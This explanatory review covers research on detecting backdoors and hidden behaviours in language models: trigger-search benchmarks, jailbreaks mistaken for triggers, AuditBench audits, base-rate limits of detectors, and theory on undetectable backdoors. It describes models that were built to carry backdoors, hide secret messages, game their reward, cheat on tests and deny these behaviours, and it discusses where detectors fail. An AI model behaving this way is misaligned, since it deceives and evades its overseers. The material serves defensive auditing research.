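In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain that they tell the investigator the behaviour because models have countless harmless responses that closely resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore mostly turn up false alarms. They withhold the training data because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples afterwards, and because outside auditors may never have had access to it.

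The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe. Others make its answers very negative, either in general or about one named person. The triggers include single words, phrases, a writing style and a mention of that person.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained to stop refusing, the trigger worked on 97% of the prompts.

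This result shows that an investigator can often recognise a trigger, but not necessarily that they can discover one. The researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Having the trigger on the list helps only a little when it is one token long, because an investigator could try every token in the vocabulary. It helps much more with longer triggers, because there are too many possible phrases to try.

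Some of the failures, however, may be due to weak backdoors rather than the method. Even the strongest backdoor for negative answers worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one, and ranking triggers by success rate can't be expected to find one that rarely works.

When a backdoor responds to a concept, an investigator may only need to find a related phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing when a prompt referred to Joe Biden in any of various ways. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also had this effect, up to 97% of the time. An investigator who found these phrases would not know the exact trigger, but would learn that the model stops refusing when a prompt mentions a prominent American politician.

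### Jailbreaks as false leads

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Jailbreaks can work on models that nobody has poisoned, and they are hard to tell from triggers because both produce the behaviour that the investigator is looking for.

Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger in these tests. It starts from a short string and keeps replacing tokens with ones that make the feared behaviour more likely. Any string that produces the behaviour counts as a success, and jailbreaks apparently far outnumber triggers, so the search found jailbreaks instead. A version that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

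Ranking a list of candidate triggers has the same problem. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers on at least 53% of prompts. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. The planted trigger still ranked first, but Hughes and colleagues admit that this ranking means nothing. In another setting with the same model, the trigger ranked 345th because ordinary tokens worked better.

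They suggest treating such weakness as a warning in itself, since a model that is vulnerable to almost any odd token is abnormal. This seems sensible, but the weakness could equally be a sign of careless fine-tuning. They also found that backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. However, they measured these differences against clean models with matching fine-tuning, which their investigator is not supposed to have.

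### How the curvature measure separates triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues try to distinguish the two by how they stop the model from refusing. They first measure how strongly the model is inclined to refuse an input $x$, by projecting its activations $h$ onto a direction $\hat d$ associated with refusal:

$$B(\theta,x)=h(\theta,x)\cdot\hat d$$

The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ shows which weights the refusal depends on. The researchers then calculate how much this gradient changes when the input changes slightly, and take the largest singular value of the resulting matrix:

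$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1(x)=\lVert M\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$$

A large $\sigma_1$ means that the input and the refusal weights are closely linked. The score of a candidate $c$ compares this link with and without the candidate in the prompt:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x\text{ with }c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

The idea is that a trigger disconnects the refusal signal from the weights that normally produce it, whereas a jailbreak lowers the signal but leaves the connection in place. A model with one weight and one input, $B=\theta x$ with $\theta=1$ and $x=4$, illustrates the difference.

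| Input | Refusal signal | Its value | Mixed derivative | Score ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\theta x$ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| With the trigger | $0.1\,\theta x$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With a jailbreak | $\theta x-3.6$ | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Both additions reduce the refusal signal to 0.4, so the model's behaviour would not tell them apart, but only the trigger lowers the score.

Hughes and colleagues kept candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and then discarded those with a score above 0.8. They report that this removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The phrases about American politicians scored between 0.14 and 0.22.

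One reason for caution about this result is that the published chart shows a single averaged point for the triggers at each model size, and an average can pass the cut-off even if some individual triggers fail it. Another is that the cut-off is 0.7 in the description of the method but 0.8 in the results, and an investigator would have to choose a value without knowing which candidates are triggers. In the post, combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger a less impressive 42% of the time, against 0% for gradient-based search.

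*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the same benchmark, is more pessimistic than the full paper. It concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors, and that a search will probably find jailbreaks instead. The full paper says that triggers can be recovered, though it also says that no method finds every backdoor. The two differ mainly in emphasis, and the full paper's more hopeful conclusion depends heavily on a test in which the trigger was among the candidates. The team calls the benchmark's backdoors unrealistically simple and expects that a defence which fails on them will also fail on more sophisticated ones.

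### AuditBench and interpretability tools in an auditor's hands

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case in which an auditor doesn't know what behaviour to look for. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is hiding messages about AI welfare in text, but only when the model believes it is writing training data for other models.

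The researchers taught half of the models using conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half using 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models then tended to admit to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder method for half of the models and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The auditor made 16 attempts for each combination of suspect model and tool.

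| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts of standard safety tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a steering vector intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

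The three best tools use only the model's outputs. One tool has the model write a user's message, which is also how Microsoft's scanner gets a model to reproduce its training data. One hidden behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, and models with this behaviour wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages indicated what to test, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the milder training. None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour.

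Those tools did help in some cases. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In one of these models, which was hostile to AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With it, the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but two of the tools based on outputs led to 15 successes on the same model. On models trained on conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference, and after the stronger training they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points on average.

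Extra information made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could distract it from questions that would have worked. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other cases, the agent had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

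The weak results partly reflect how the agent used the tools. The tools based on outputs did no better than chat alone until the researchers automated them, because the agent rarely used them well. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have had the model continue plain text, it never did. A more capable agent or an experienced person might get more out of the internal tools too. Most of these behaviours also differ from a backdoor with a rare trigger. Several, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary answers, so they are easier to find by simply talking to the model.

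### Access to the training data

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had already attempted such an audit in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four found the hidden objective.

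The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only prompt the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The data was especially informative because the model had learned about the flaws from documents that described them. After noticing one strange habit, a team could search the data for text about it and find descriptions of other habits.

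Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the unsuccessful one lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. AuditBench suggests that it may have been the data. Its agent gained little overall from several ways of examining the model's internals, but it couldn't search the training examples or compare the model with its original version. In a separate 2025 test by Taylor and colleagues, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their abilities.

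TrojAI provides some evidence that access to a model's original version helps detection. Reese and colleagues report that detection became much easier when the organisers made the poisoned models by fine-tuning one known model, because a detector could examine what had changed. This mainly helped weight analysis, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. All the rounds on large language models used fine-tuned public models, which may have contributed to the perfect scores.

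An organisation that fine-tunes a public model can keep both the original model and the exact data it used. But even a complete copy of the data would have helped the successful teams less if the documents had not described what the model was learning. A model can, for example, learn a preference from lists of numbers that never mention that preference.

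## How much a positive or negative finding proves

A detector's detection rate is the probability that it flags a model that has a backdoor. To interpret a positive finding, a reader needs the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor. This can be very different from the detection rate, because it also depends on how common backdoors are and how often the detector flags clean models.

### Why most alarms can be false

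Let $\pi$ be the share of models that have a backdoor, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Microsoft's trigger scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed response, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to conclude that the false positive rate $f$ is zero, which would make every alarm correct. At 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as 21%, the solution to $(1-f)^{13}=0.05$. To bring this limit below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

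The table shows the chance that an alarm is correct for a detection rate of 88%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.4% |

The first row resembles the test conditions in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, where about half of the models had backdoors. The last row may be closer to what someone faces when scanning downloaded models, although nobody knows the true share with backdoors. If 100 out of 100,000 models have backdoors, the detector flags 88 of them and, at a false positive rate of 1%, also flags 999 clean models, so only about 8% of the flagged models have backdoors. Uncertainty about the detection rate matters much less. A result of 36 out of 41 is compatible with true rates from about 74% to 96%, but over that range the 8%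 only moves between 7% and 9%.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance of a backdoor about eighty-fold and justifies a more demanding test. A reconstructed trigger that works on new prompts is much stronger evidence than a score, if the investigator can rule out a jailbreak or an ordinary weakness. Even then, the reconstructed trigger may not be in the training data, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers in backdoored models.

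Measuring false alarms also requires clean models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* points out that most of the earlier methods it reviews choose their settings using models known to be clean, and that someone who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead.

Methodological flaws may also make published rates too favourable. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences and found at least one of nine such flaws in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the flaws they contained. In one of the reviewers' own experiments, letting a fifth of the test data leak into fine-tuning raised F1 scores by about 0.08 to 0.11. The review also covers work on finding software bugs, so it doesn't measure how inflated the figures for backdoor detectors are.

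### What a clean scan leaves open

If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a clean result from the same detector lowers the chance from 0.1% to about 0.012%. That chance is low mainly because backdoors were assumed to be rare. The 88% detection rate applies only to backdoors like those in the test. If the detector could never find half of the backdoors in circulation, its overall detection rate would be 44%, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.057%. A clean result is no evidence against a kind of backdoor that the detector never finds.

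*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for example, describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter, however they phrase it. When the model generated text freely, as in the first step of Microsoft's scanner, only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. A single related text would give the scanner's search for recurring strings very little material. The experiment imitated only that first step, with one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it doesn't show what a full scan would have reported.

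A scan can support a statement such as "we found no fixed phrase that makes this model give a constant response", but not "this model has no backdoor", which covers every possible trigger and behaviour. A useful certificate would have to state which triggers and behaviours the scanner looks for and how often it detects each in models of similar size.

### When detection is possible in theory

Better scanners cannot remove this limit entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find.

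*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger, as someone monitoring a model in use would.

They define the task as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain design. The attacker picks an ordinary function $f$ from the class and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$. The attacker replies with a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

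$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The two functions agree on almost all inputs but disagree on the trigger. With equal probability, the defender gets either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it was given. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could start from a function that already had an oddity and remove it, and the defender could not know which version was the original.

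The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. A class with a high VC dimension is flexible enough to contain many odd functions. For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

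where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Detection becomes nearly certain when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender checks a suspect input by learning the function again. They sample some inputs, label them with the function they were given, learn a new function from these examples and compare the two functions' answers on the suspect input. They repeat this many times with new samples and flag the input if most of the new functions disagree with the original answer. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, but large enough to learn from.

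Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then avoids all the altered ones at least 80% of the time, and the proof limits the defender's overall error to about 0.15%. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, the sample can contain only about 200 inputs, which is too few to guarantee anything. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to detect in this game, although it is harder to detect by ordinary testing. This is because the defender here doesn't have to find the trigger, and a function that makes an exception for very few inputs is unusual in its class.

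The guarantee is impractical for language models because a network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also show that any class that can be learned efficiently, meaning in realistic computing time, can be defended efficiently. However, they show that under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all circuits of moderate size cannot be defended efficiently.

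Decision trees are one example where looking at the mechanism works better than learning the function again. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1,000 in $2^{20}$ random inputs, or about 0.1%, reach a leaf after 20 or more questions. Suppose a backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in $2^{40}$, and the trigger passes through $a$ questions in the original and $b$ in the backdoored tree. The two trees also disagree on every other input that has the same answers to all these questions. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so $a+b$ must be at least 40 and one of the two paths must have at least 20 questions. Because the trigger was chosen at random, its path in the original tree is very unlikely to be that long. The defender can therefore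 flag any input that takes 20 or more questions in the tree being checked, without running that tree on anything else.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence and say that there are few examples. Interpretability researchers would like such a defence for neural networks, but nobody has yet found an equally simple sign that an input is an exception.

The game lets the attacker change the function in any way. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker attacker, who can teach the model a secret rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko's main argument is that if training on $m$ labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, then a defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. The attacker therefore cannot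 teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one case, the secret rule depended on whether the number at a certain position in a list of 16 was large. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

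This is encouraging about poisoned data, but the defender must already have representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko says the result concerns working out the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. In a further test, the defender had to obtain the examples by trigger inversion. Inversion worked for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to be present, though it usually needed more examples, and it mostly failed with ten strings. The inversion method was also given the planted response.

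### Why the weights do not identify the training data

Even when the trigger and the behaviour are known, an investigator cannot, in general, infer from the weights what the training data contained, because different datasets can produce the same model. For example, a model that learns the average of its training data ends up with a weight of 2 whether the data are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 or 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, although only the first set contains an outlier.

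The same must hold for language models. A model with 13 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 0.2 trillion bits, while its training text, at 20 tokens per weight and 15 bits per token, takes up about 3.9 trillion. There are far more possible texts of that length than possible weight files, so many different texts must lead to the same file. Most of these texts are gibberish. An investigator may recover memorised fragments of the training data, but not a complete list of its contents.

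The same training data can produce different models because training also depends on random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some simple networks, the same data can give either a clean model or a backdoored one, depending on those numbers.

An investigator can learn even less about intent from the weights. Suppose the investigator finds 300 web pages in which an odd phrase comes before broken code. An attacker could have written them, or a faulty program could have copied one forum signature onto every page. To find out which, the investigator has to check who published the pages, when they appeared, and whether anyone stood to gain.

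### The dispute over how reliable interpretability can become

Researchers disagree about how far better tools could reduce these uncertainties. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that interpretability could become something like an MRI scan for AI. He wants a scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and that developers would repeat after each attempt to fix a model. His main reason is that a deceptive model can behave well during tests, so its behaviour is unreliable evidence. He said he would "bet strongly" on such a scan within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

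As evidence, he cites the rapid progress on features and circuits, and the audit in which several teams found a planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also acknowledges that much work remains. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejects his earlier belief that looking inside models was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. He now thinks people who hold this belief apply a double standard, because they see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability, such as superposition and the errors in every current tool. He expects neither approach to be highly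 reliable against systems much more intelligent than people, and recommends combining many imperfect methods whose errors differ.

The part of his argument about proving a negative applies most directly to backdoors. Someone who finds no sign of deception can't easily know that they haven't missed it, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. A reader suggested running only the part one understands. Another participant replied that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. The unexplained remainder could easily contain a backdoor.

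Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda later corrected his post because Amodei had not claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path. They also use different standards. A scan that caught 90% of faults would meet Amodei's goal of finding most problems, but would fall short of the 99.9% that Nanda mentions as a possible meaning of high reliability.

Nanda has since moved further from the idea of understanding a whole model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple and boring but effective. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team now prefers work it can test on current models, and gave an example from Anthropic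 where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In January 2026, Amodei again argued for looking inside models to diagnose faults, as one of several defences.

Present evidence seems to support Nanda's caution more when the task is to rule out a backdoor. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals added little to what investigators could learn by questioning it. Amodei's hope is more plausible when the task is to confirm a suspected fault, because an investigator can change the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of this research, and a clean result from an impressive tool could easily produce it.

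### What records add

Investigators can answer some questions from good records that they can't answer from the weights. A developer can compute a hash of each file in a dataset, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the list of hashes. An investigator can then check that the data hasn't changed since the developer signed the list, which would reveal whether someone had deleted poisoned examples afterwards. The signature doesn't show that the data was clean when it was signed, or that the developer used it to train this model.

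Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger safeguard, in which whoever trains the model supplies a mathematical proof that they followed the agreed procedure. The person checking the proof would have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The safeguard is better suited to a customer who only rents computers than to one who relies on the provider to decide how to train the model.

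A log of sources records which website or contractor each document came from, and when. If one document is poisoned, the investigator can examine everything else from the same source, including examples that no detector flagged. Logs also change the base rate. If they show that a model was trained on data from a supplier known to be compromised, the investigator might start from a chance of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The same alarm, with a false positive rate of 1%, would then be right 91% of the time instead of 8%.

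Saved checkpoints help show when a model's behaviour changed. With 64 checkpoints, an investigator who knows the trigger can find the first one that shows the behaviour in about six tests by halving the range each time, provided the behaviour persists once it appears. The poison may have entered earlier, however. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining became strong only during later fine-tuning.

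A trusted earlier checkpoint can also help to find an unknown trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the suspect model's weights with the checkpoint's and ranks each token by how unusual the difference is compared with clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was often part of the trigger, in vocabularies of 49,152 tokens in most experiments and 151,665 in the largest model. The method never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if the model may be dangerous. However, an attacker who knows about the method can evade it.

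Christiano and colleagues likewise suggest that access to the whole training process, including the dataset, may reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. They propose this as a research direction and have not proved it for neural networks.

Official guidance and law now recommend or require some of these records. NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats data poisoning as its own class of attack and recommends publishing hashes so that people who download web data can check that nobody has changed it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to manage the quality and origin of their training data and, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028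 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers who release new general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of the training content. An investigator may learn from the summary which sources to suspect, but it doesn't list the individual documents they would need to examine.
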